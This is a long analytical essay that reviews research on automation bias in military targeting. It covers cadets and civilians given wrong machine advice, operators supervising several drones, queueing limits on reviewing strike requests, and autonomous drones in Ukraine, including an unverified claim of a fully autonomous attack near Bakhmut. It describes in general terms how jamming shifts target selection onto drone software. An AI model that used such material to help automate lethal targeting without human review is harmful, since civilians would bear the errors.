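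On the other hand, some features of the experiment made it easier to resist the robot's advice. Participants had no deadline, the robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and they had to give their own answer before it gave one. Holbrook and colleagues propose requiring a period of deliberation before people see a machine's advice. Their results suggest that recording an answer first isn't enough when people can no longer check the evidence for it.

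No other team appears to have published a direct replication, but two military studies test related questions. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 54 Australian officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon that protected soldiers on reconnaissance. The cadets watched film clips of a person approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels like those recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets, and again found no significant effect.

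The obvious difference is that the cadets could see the person while they decided. The researchers limit their conclusion to simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. But the labels were also easier to ignore than a robot that disagrees aloud with an answer you have just given, so seeing the person may not be the whole explanation.

The cadets' independence from the software did not make them accurate. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision in the clear clips was 94 percent when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 percent when he held an oddly shaped camera, which means most cadets would have shot the man with the camera. A correct label could have identified the camera, yet labels made no measurable difference overall. The model assumes that labels work equally well for rifles and cameras, so it could miss a benefit confined to the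 camera. Still, people who trust their own eyes too much can make fatal errors that software would have detected.

The second study used a replica of targeting software that a military uses. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the experiment, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. The paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), covers two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

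The abstract calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to "widespread fears of automation bias". The sample is far larger than the Australian one and consists of people with military experience, so the result should count against any claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. But Shereshevsky asks for caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli study by Shereshevsky and his colleagues compared trust in a machine with trust in a human, while the robot experiments by Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after bad advice. Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose an officer approves 90 percent of the strikes that a colleague recommends and 80 percent of those that software recommends, however good the recommendation is. He trusts the software less than his colleague but still approves 80 percent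 of its bad recommendations.

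## West Point cadets and civilians given machine advice

Comparing how often soldiers and civilians follow bad machine advice requires giving both groups the same task, with known right answers. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed such a task and gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave it to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians did, but military training may not be the reason, and some of the published percentages are easy to misread.

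### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They could tell by comparing the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail with a guide.

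Everyone first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether their answer was right. Ten more followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the next five after practice, the features were partly covered but still recognisable. The last five were harder, and one feature could be hidden completely.

After each answer, an adviser called the aircraft friendly or enemy, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being in testing. They chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, so a well-tested adviser was wrong as often as one still in testing. On average, one round in nine had no advice and no chance to change the answer.

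People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised this rate by less than two percentage points, and a harder round raised it by three or four. People switched most often for a human when the adviser had been well tested, but more often for an algorithm when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they thought even an unfinished algorithm would do better than a half-trained analyst.

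Most participants were bad at the task. In the practice rounds they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5 right, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by changing the answer, so a switch in this experiment isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to recognise its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. To test this, they scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1.

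The results seem to fit. The predicted chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top.

The fall at the top is smaller than these figures suggest. In the regression, a person with index score *x* has log-odds of switching that differ from those of a person with a score of zero by

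1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This is highest when *x* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16 percent figure is for a score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19 percent. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is very little evidence about experts.

The curve also shows how often people switched answers, counting a switch from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow an algorithm, but it doesn't show that experts follow it only when they should.

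### The cadets' results

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues report that 236 of the 529 West Point cadets they invited completed the task in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory international relations course and earned a small bonus in it for taking part. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22, but 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.

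The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, and only when the advice came from an algorithm. The civilians changed their answers to follow wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 percent), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent).

These percentages are shares of all rounds with advice from an algorithm, including those in which the advice was right. For the civilians, that means 9 percent of 1,592 rounds. The arithmetic confirms this, since 702 people playing five easy rounds each, with an algorithm as the adviser in four of the nine conditions, should produce about 1,560 such rounds. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, the share of wrong advice that people followed was about twice as high. The researchers' regression, which includes only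 rounds with wrong advice, estimates that share at 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets.

These rates understate how persuasive the advice was, because someone who has already called a friendly plane an enemy can't be misled by an algorithm that makes the same mistake. In practice, the civilians were right 52 percent of the time and the cadets 77 percent. If they were equally accurate in the easy rounds, the civilians gave up about 35 percent of the right answers that the algorithm contradicted, and the cadets about 10 percent. The civilians may have improved with practice, but if they were right 65 percent of the time, they still gave up 28 percent of those answers, far more than the cadets.

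### A misleading figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 45.1 percent of the civilians' rounds and 44.4 percent of the cadets'. They define it as rejecting correct advice, but they count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly calls a plane friendly, gets the same answer from the algorithm and keeps her own therefore appears to count as averse to algorithms.

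The counts are hard to explain any other way. The civilians received correct advice in roughly 796 of their 1,592 rounds and reportedly rejected it 718 times, which would mean they rejected about 90 percent of it. But if their first answers were right as often as in practice, they disagreed with correct advice only about 380 times, so in at least 330 of the 718 cases they must have already agreed with it. For the cadets, no more than about 60 of the 229 cases can be real rejections.

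This also explains why the two groups look so similar. The advice is correct in about half the rounds, and in most of those rounds people keep their first answer, whether or not they agree with the algorithm. Any group that seldom switches will have a figure a little below 50 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, and that both groups reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The second claim may be true, but these counts don't establish either one.

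The overall rates of switching are also inconsistent. They are 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets in the summary tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 percent, about half as high, in the discussion of the results. Including the rounds without advice would lower the civilians' rate only to about 20 percent. Leaving out the harder rounds is unlikely to halve it either, since difficulty made so little difference in the nine-country survey. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it hardly affects the comparison between the groups, because cadets switched about 60 percent as often as civilians in both sets of figures.

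The description of the adviser also influenced the cadets more than the civilians. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost equal. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was sensible because they had no other basis for judging the adviser, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice. If a manufacturer exaggerates how well it has tested its software, people who respond to such assurances will follow the software's mistakes more often.

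### Is training the reason?

Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference, and nobody measured the effect of West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI. Defense One (2026) nevertheless writes that those efforts "seemed to work". It also describes the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, although the adviser was not a chatbot.

The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft, which would have given them a reason to ignore the algorithm when they could see, for example, that the wing tips were wrong. The researchers tried to account for this by including practice scores in their regression, along with age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. With these controls, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.39 times the civilians' odds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.81.

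That adjustment leaves most of the real difference in skill in place, however, because five practice aircraft are too few to measure a person's skill. If everyone had guessed, scores would have had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The civilians' scores had a standard deviation of 25, so most of the differences between them were luck.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the army. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. But whether people follow an algorithm may well depend on what they have heard about algorithms, and the researchers acknowledge that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes partly from new tools that appeared in those three years. The cadets may also have tried harder because the director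 of their course invited them. Comparing the cadets only with the young Americans in the survey would remove the difference in nationality, though that group would be small.

In the regression, background in AI made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong advice. If education about AI explained the gap, people with more background would be expected to follow it less often. The cadets' average score on the index was 0.41, almost exactly where switching peaks on the curve fitted to the nine-country data. This comparison is rough, because the two studies weighted the parts of the index differently and the peak in the raw averages comes earlier, near 0.2. Still, it gives no support to the idea that the cadets did well because they knew more about AI.

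Their opinion of AI may have mattered more. Civilians who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. A cadet who has just identified four practice aircraft out of five, and doubts that an algorithm is better than a person, has good reason to keep her answer. But general attitudes to AI did not predict errors in the regression, and the researchers did not ask participants how good they thought this particular algorithm was.

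A direct test would compare cadets before and after a course on AI, or assign some of them to the course at random. It would also need to cover errors of omission, which could not occur in this experiment because either an adviser gave advice or the round ended. The cadets were in no danger during the survey, which took about 12 minutes, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone.

### Why people followed the robot more often

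In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people changed their answers in 58 to 67 percent of disagreements. The civilians' 9.0 percent here is a share of all rounds, so the two are not directly comparable. Because the advice was random in both experiments, the figures can be converted to the same basis.

| | Drone simulation, first experiment | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
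| First answers that were right | 72% | 52% (in practice) | 77% (in practice) |
| Right answers given up, as a share of all rounds with machine advice | 19% | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | 38% | about 18% | about 8% |
| As a share of right answers that the machine contradicted | 53% | about 35% | about 10% |

On the same measure, the people in the drone simulation gave up right answers about twice as often as the young civilians and five times as often as the cadets. The gap with the civilians is even smaller in the last row, because they had fewer right answers to give up.

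The most obvious reason for the remaining gap is that the aircraft task had an answer people could check. Anyone who knows what to look for can tell the aircraft apart by the shape of a wing tip, whereas participants in the drone simulation had only their memory. Feedback may also have helped, since the cadets learned during practice that they were usually right and the drone participants got no feedback.

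This explanation works better for the cadets than for the civilians. Most of the civilians could hardly tell the aircraft apart even with unlimited time, so having the evidence in front of them can't have done much to protect them. Feedback should have made them more willing to switch, since it showed them they were doing little better than chance. The results from the harder rounds also count against the explanation. When Horowitz and Kahn hid a feature completely, switching rose by only three or four percentage points, though these rounds always came last and people's behaviour may have changed by then for other reasons.

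Something else must have kept the civilians from switching. The survey reminded them of their first answer before they gave their final one, which may have encouraged them not to change it. Some may also have clicked through without reading the advice. The robot's body is an unlikely explanation, since advice in a text box was nearly as persuasive. To learn how much visible evidence matters, researchers would have to give two groups the same task and adviser, leaving the picture on the screen for one group and removing it for the other.

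### What officers say they would trust

Surveys, by contrast, measure which kinds of AI military personnel would be willing to work with. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel, describes an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military AI and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in how the military used the AI, how accurate it was, how many civilians and soldiers died, and who oversaw it, so Lushenko could estimate how each feature affected trust.

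The officers trusted AI more when it didn't kill, when a human supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply when AI carried out strikes on its own. For strike systems with no human to hold accountable, one officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy". They also trusted AI more when its use complied with international law, even if they heard that China or Russia was adopting similar technology.

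In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) presents what appears to be the same survey as evidence about decisions at the highest level of war. He argues that it contradicts scholars who claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey shows that the officers had standards, but it did not require them to notice an error. An officer can sincerely demand 95 percent accuracy and still approve a wrong target because he believes the software meets that standard.

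A month later, Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept AI that misidentified targets more often, particularly if it contributed most to the mission's success. These results give little support to the idea that officer training in general makes young people wary of inaccurate machines. West Point may teach the subject better, or people may tolerate errors in an imaginary weapon that they would reject in an aircraft they can see.

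The Israeli targeting study comes closer to a real decision because its participants had to approve or refuse strikes. Shereshevsky uses it to argue that legal scholars have repeated the claim that soldiers rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The West Point results support him insofar as the cadets resisted most bad advice. But he and his colleagues report how willing people were to approve strikes, which doesn't show whether the strikes were justified. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier on Security, features that explained the software's recommendations made participants less averse to it and more thoughtful, though greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

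One reader's summary in the comments there lists other influences on the Israeli participants. Those who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative views. If that summary is accurate, an officer's decision depends partly on feelings that have nothing to do with the software's reliability and that better information about it would not change.

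People can also resist bad advice by ignoring the machine entirely. The Australian cadets whom Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested may have done this with the labels from Athena AI, a commercial system. In a related article, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the researchers question the usual assumption that people always give a machine's data some weight.

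Ignoring a machine's advice lowers accuracy when the advice is good, but not when it is random. Suppose an operator is right 77 percent of the time, like the cadets in practice, and her software is right 90 percent of the time and makes different mistakes. If she gives way in a quarter of their disagreements, whoever is right, she will be right about 80 percent of the time. If she always gave way, she would be right 90 percent of the time. In the West Point task she would have looked like a careful judge of machine advice, because the algorithm there was wrong half the time.

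## One operator supervising several aircraft

In the experiments on machine advice, participants judged one target at a time and had little else to do, but drone operators may soon have to watch several aircraft at once. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, write that three people directly controlled each Predator drone, with many more in support, and that the goal was to have one person run several aircraft. That person would give a computer a plan, watch it fly the aircraft and step in when something went wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. Ernst et al. expect a similar change for fighter pilots, with less effort spent on flying and more on managing the drones that escort them.

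A supervisor who doesn't trust the software can still approve a wrong target because there is no time to check it. To distinguish this from misplaced trust, we need to know how much checking one person can do.

### Watching an aircraft fly itself

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation in process plants and aircraft cockpits can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks include watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs, both of which people do badly.

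Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Drone crews work much longer than that. A Predator operator quoted in Jevglevskaja and Galliott's *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) remembered watching the same house for at least eleven hours a day for a month. This is one person's recollection, and a house with people coming and going holds attention better than a display that rarely changes, but the important moment on such a shift may last only a few seconds.

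An automatic alarm, such as software that marks trucks on a video, can monitor the video instead of the operator. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and Bainbridge warns that people stop monitoring equipment properly once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and the operator has to step in just when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what has been going on. Plant operators sometimes came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took charge, but someone who must act at once has very little information. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Predator that crashed in Bosnia in 1999 after ice formed on it. The crew had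 only one aircraft to look after, but the extra work of dealing with an unfamiliar problem delayed them too long.

Bainbridge argues that the supervisor has an impossible task. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide which results to accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which people supervising several simulated drones could understand the computer's plans but not the reasons for them, so they couldn't tell how good the plans were.

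The argument is less convincing when the supervisor knows something that the computer doesn't. An operator who sees children next to a truck has a reason to hold fire, even if she doesn't understand how the software identified the truck. She needs time to look at the video, but she doesn't have to repeat the computer's work.

### Approval or veto

A human in the loop must approve the computer's actions before it carries them out, while a human on the loop can veto them. In experiments on the veto, the computer announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless the person objects.

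Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control with two kinds of automation in an experiment that Mitchell and colleagues summarise. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones. They performed best and knew most about what was happening when the computer needed their approval to act, although they didn't always find the work easier. Under manual control, their performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

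Ruff's team later compared approval and veto again, with two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. When the computer announced an action, participants with a veto usually carried it out themselves before the computer could, which the researchers had not intended. In a follow-up with four drones, the team varied how long participants had to object. Approval and veto still gave similar results, but participants felt more overloaded and performed worse with shorter time limits.

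Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these participants either weren't evaluating the computer's recommendations properly or didn't trust the computer. Someone who doesn't evaluate a recommendation relies on the computer too much, while someone who distrusts the computer and wants to carry out the recommendation personally may rely on it too little. A participant might also have clicked just to clear the announcement from the screen and move on to the next task. The record would be the same in all three cases, with a human ordering every action.

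The main danger of a veto is that the drone attacks if a busy operator does nothing, whereas a drone that needs approval holds its fire. Ruff's participants nearly always responded in time, so the experiments also provide little evidence about this danger.

### Four drones in half an hour

Mitchell and colleagues gave their own participants a harder task. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officers in training, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. None had operated military drones, but all trained for at least 90 minutes. Each took part in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. These events included new targets, new threats and system failures.

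The researchers divided the participants into four groups of three. One group worked from tables of times, and a second had the same information as a coloured timeline. A third had the timeline and a computer that warned of busy periods and suggested how to reschedule targets. In these three groups, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired them automatically, and participants had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

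Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used the data to study how long a drone waits when it needs help. On average, drones waited 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do, 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds while the operator had not noticed the problem. Failure to notice accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

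When a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, the researchers inferred that the operator hadn't noticed the problem. An operator who had noticed and was thinking before touching the mouse could look the same, so the figures probably overstate how often people were unaware. But each session lasted only half an hour, about as long as people can keep a good watch, so the experiment can't show how much more operators would miss late in a long shift.

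In the harder session, the group with scheduling advice did worst. They tried to perfect the schedule for the minutes ahead and neglected what the drones were doing at that moment. The computer's suggestions relieved the busy periods it had identified but sometimes created new ones. Participants spent so much time adjusting the schedule that the advice added to their overload.

The group with a veto had the best scores, but in the harder session, only its advantage over the group with scheduling advice was statistically significant. The veto group also had little attention to spare. They took as long to answer questions from a simulated commander as the group that worked from tables. Mitchell and colleagues think these users had to work to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out themselves.

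During both sessions, urgent messages with a sound alert removed some targets from the list. Participants still destroyed a removed target once in the easier session and seven times in the harder one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the easier session and three in the harder one, so the error rates were roughly 4 percent (1 in 24) and 19 percent (7 in 36). The actual number of chances varied with how far each participant got.

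Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that people with a veto destroyed more of these targets, but their statistical test found no significant difference between the groups. With three people in each group and eight errors in total, the experiment is too small to show which arrangement is safer. The increase from one error to seven is better evidence, because the same twelve people took part in both sessions.

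### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers who study ground robots call the number that one person can control the fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to put it right. The formula is

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose a drone can patrol for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. While it patrols, the operator can attend to nine others for 1 minute each. The operator can therefore supervise 10 drones in total, a fan-out of 10.

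This assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and that no two drones ever need help together. Cummings and Mitchell correct for this by adding the wait time (*WT*), which covers both the time a drone spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each drone in the example waits an average of 2 minutes, the fan-out drops from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. In the harder session of the experiment, correcting for waiting time reduced the predicted limit by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the group. The group with a veto had the smallest reduction, so waiting lowered the limit even when firing was automatic.

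The corrected formula gives a cautious estimate. It counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's work, although an operator who hasn't noticed a problem may be idle. The wait time also depends on how many drones the operator already has. Cummings and Mitchell measured it with four, and with two the queues would probably have been shorter and the predicted limit higher. The researchers describe the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone can control.

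The task matters at least as much as the formula. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which people could control from 1 to 12 unmanned aircraft. Navy personnel also managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawks effectively, according to Mitchell and colleagues, but these are cruise missiles that fly themselves, although an operator can redirect them, and never have to land. Cummings describes an interface for this job with a map of all the missiles and targets and a time bar showing launch, impact and remaining fuel. Operators who use it to choose among known targets don't have to work out from video what a truck is carrying.

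Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older fan-out models are still too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves. Neglect time, for example, may be long because a drone flies well or because its operator tolerates poor performance. Perkins also objects that the models assume a person deals with one robot at a time, whereas the operator of a swarm may give one command to many drones. A group command could save a lot of time when the drones have to move to a new area, but it saves much less when each has found a different truck, unless the operator approves all the attacks together.

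### When several strike requests arrive together

Suppose the operator in the example supervises four drones, the number the corrected formula allows. Routine work takes 4 minutes in every 10. Then all four drones report a possible rocket launcher within a few seconds. Each report takes 90 seconds to review, because the operator has to open the video, look for civilians, check the location against a map and decide. The trucks will reach a wood in 4 minutes.

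People can't make several complicated decisions at once, so the requests form a queue. At 90 seconds per review, the operator needs 6 minutes to check all four and has finished only two when the trucks reach the wood. The other two trucks escape if the drones need approval to attack. If the drones instead attack after 4 minutes unless the operator objects, they attack two trucks that nobody has finished checking. If the operator had only 30 seconds to object, as in the experiment, all four drones would attack before the operator finished the first review.

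The operator could save time by reviewing each truck for only 60 seconds, or by approving or vetoing some without looking. At least one drone will probably also need routine help during these 6 minutes. Switching between videos takes time too, because the operator must remember or work out what each drone was doing. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this time separately, since mouse clicks show when someone selects a drone but not when he understands its situation.

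Averages hide this problem. Four reviews take 6 minutes, which is only 10 percent of an hour. To see what happens when requests keep coming, we can calculate the operator's utilisation, the share of time that he or she spends working on them:

utilisation = requests per hour × seconds per review / 3,600

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With 90-second reviews, an operator reaches that level at 28 requests per hour and has no time left at 40. The table assumes that the operator has no other work and that requests arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory then gives an average wait of *us* / (2(1 − *u*)) seconds, where *u* is utilisation, the fraction of time the operator is busy, and *s* is the length of a review in seconds.

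| Requests per hour | Utilisation with 90-second reviews | Average wait before a review begins | Longest review that keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15 seconds | 360 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 28 | 70% | 105 seconds | 129 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 405 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 40 | 100% | Keeps growing | 90 seconds |
| 60 | 150% | Keeps growing | 60 seconds |
| 120 | 300% | Keeps growing | 30 seconds |

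Increasing requests from 28 to 36 per hour adds less than a third to the work but makes the average wait almost four times as long, because an operator with little free time takes longer to catch up after a busy spell. Real waits would probably be longer still, since drones flying over the same convoy will tend to find targets at the same time.

If 60 requests arrive per hour and the operator can fully review at most 40, the queue grows by 20 every hour. After one hour, a new request would wait about 30 minutes, and by then the truck may have left or a family may have walked up to it.

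Better autopilots could make operator overload worse. They lengthen neglect time, the period a drone can fly unattended, so one person can supervise more aircraft, but they don't shorten the review of a strike. Suppose each drone proposes five targets an hour and each review takes 90 seconds. An operator with 4 drones would spend 30 minutes of every hour on reviews. With 12 drones, each hour would bring 90 minutes of reviews, and the operator would fall behind even if every drone flew perfectly.

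### Too busy to check, or persuaded

Suppose an operator receives 60 attack requests an hour for ten hours, 10 percent of the 600 proposed targets are wrong, and a 90-second review catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. If he had time to review every request, he would approve 12 wrongful attacks. At 90 seconds each, however, he could review only 400. If he approved the other 200 unseen, he would let through 8 wrong targets he had reviewed and 20 he hadn't, or 28 in total. If he trusted the software completely and reviewed nothing, he would let through all 60.

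Overload explains the increase from 12 to 28 and trust the increase from 28 to 60, but the two are harder to separate in practice. An overloaded operator must choose which requests to approve without reviewing them, and will probably choose those where the software seems most reliable. He may also come to trust the software more after approving hundreds of targets without hearing of a mistake, even if nobody has checked what the drones hit.

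A low utilisation figure doesn't prove that the operator has enough time. If he gets 60 requests in an hour and spends only 20 seconds on each, his utilisation is 33 percent. He may be rushing because he expects more requests, or he may think 20 seconds is enough because the software is usually right. Researchers could test this by halving the number of requests without changing the software. If the operator then spent longer on each review and caught more errors, overload was at least part of the problem. If nothing changed, the more likely causes are trust, habit or pressure from superiors.

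The experiments so far include errors from overload and errors from too much trust in the automation. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people often gave way to the robot even though they had no deadline, so overload can't explain it. In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, participants attacked more of the cancelled targets in the session with more unexpected events. They used the same system within about an hour, and they are unlikely to have come to trust it several times as much in that time. Some of the errors came from the group who worked from tables and fired every weapon themselves, so trust in automatic firing can't explain those.

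An armed force that confuses excessive trust in the software with excessive workload will choose the wrong remedy. An operator who believes the software is nearly always right may not use extra time to check its requests. Training on automation bias will not help an operator who already doubts the software but receives 60 requests an hour that take 90 minutes to review.

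## Operators in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

People in the experiments on machine advice could always overrule the machine, but operators in current wars sometimes can't. Their drone may have no radio link, targets may arrive too fast to check, or a commander may have decided in advance which of the software's targets to accept. It is hard to find out how often any of this happens, because arms makers gain from impressive claims about their software, and armies have reasons to exaggerate the enemy's use of autonomous weapons and play down their own.

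### How jamming moves the choice of target onto the drone

A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video and sending it commands by radio. A jammer near the target can drown out those commands with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the drone receives the noise more strongly as it approaches. When the drone is 200 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the pilot is 50 times as far away. If the two transmitters are equally powerful and nothing blocks either signal, the drone then receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times as strongly as the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail in the last moments of an attack.

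Both sides in Ukraine use software that finishes the attack when a drone loses its connection to the pilot. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains that the pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a soldier or a bunker, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the connection fails. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the distance the software covers at 100 to 1,000 metres. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres per hour flies this distance in 4 to 36 seconds.

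Until the link fails, this operator can pass the five-part test. He sees the target, has chosen it himself and can still turn the drone away. Once it fails, he can't react if an ambulance stops beside the truck, and the software is unlikely to react for him. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the basic software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, which follows a moving object that stands out from the background without identifying what it is. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, also told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

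As such software improves, the pilot's choice of target matters more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes vision modules for Ukrainian drones, told the newspaper that the modules had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. This figure is preliminary and comes from the manufacturer. If it is right, and pilots select the wrong object 5 times in 100, then every 100 drones would hit four wrong objects instead of one, and 76 right ones instead of 19.

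Some newer drones have no control link. Bondar reports that Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in Russian V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025, but none in those recovered in October and November. The later drones have no control signal to jam. An onboard computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, analyses camera images to search for and select a target. Based mainly on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

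Armies can overcome jamming without going this far. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't disturb, so the pilot can see and steer to the end. The cable is heavy, though, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly as long. Armies also want drones that need fewer operators. The Cipher Brief describes how an elite Russian unit hunts Ukrainian drone crews, and mentions a brigade that reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in one week.

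The person who launches a drone without a link still chooses the area and the moment, and may choose the type of target if the software offers more than one. He makes these choices with what he knows at launch, so if the flight lasts 20 minutes, his information about the area is at least 20 minutes old when the drone attacks.

### The test near Bakhmut

In 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that drones had already killed soldiers in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports his comments to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian account of the same interview, places the test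 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew to a chosen area, searched it and attacked what they found. Nobody could watch their video or call them back.

Operators later sent ordinary piloted drones to inspect the area. Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to 24 Канал, nobody has published video of the attack or any other proof. A drone that arrives afterwards can film bodies and a wrecked truck, but something else on the battlefield may have hit them. The result also doesn't account for most of the ten drones. Several may have hit the same truck, or some may have crashed or struck something that nobody found.

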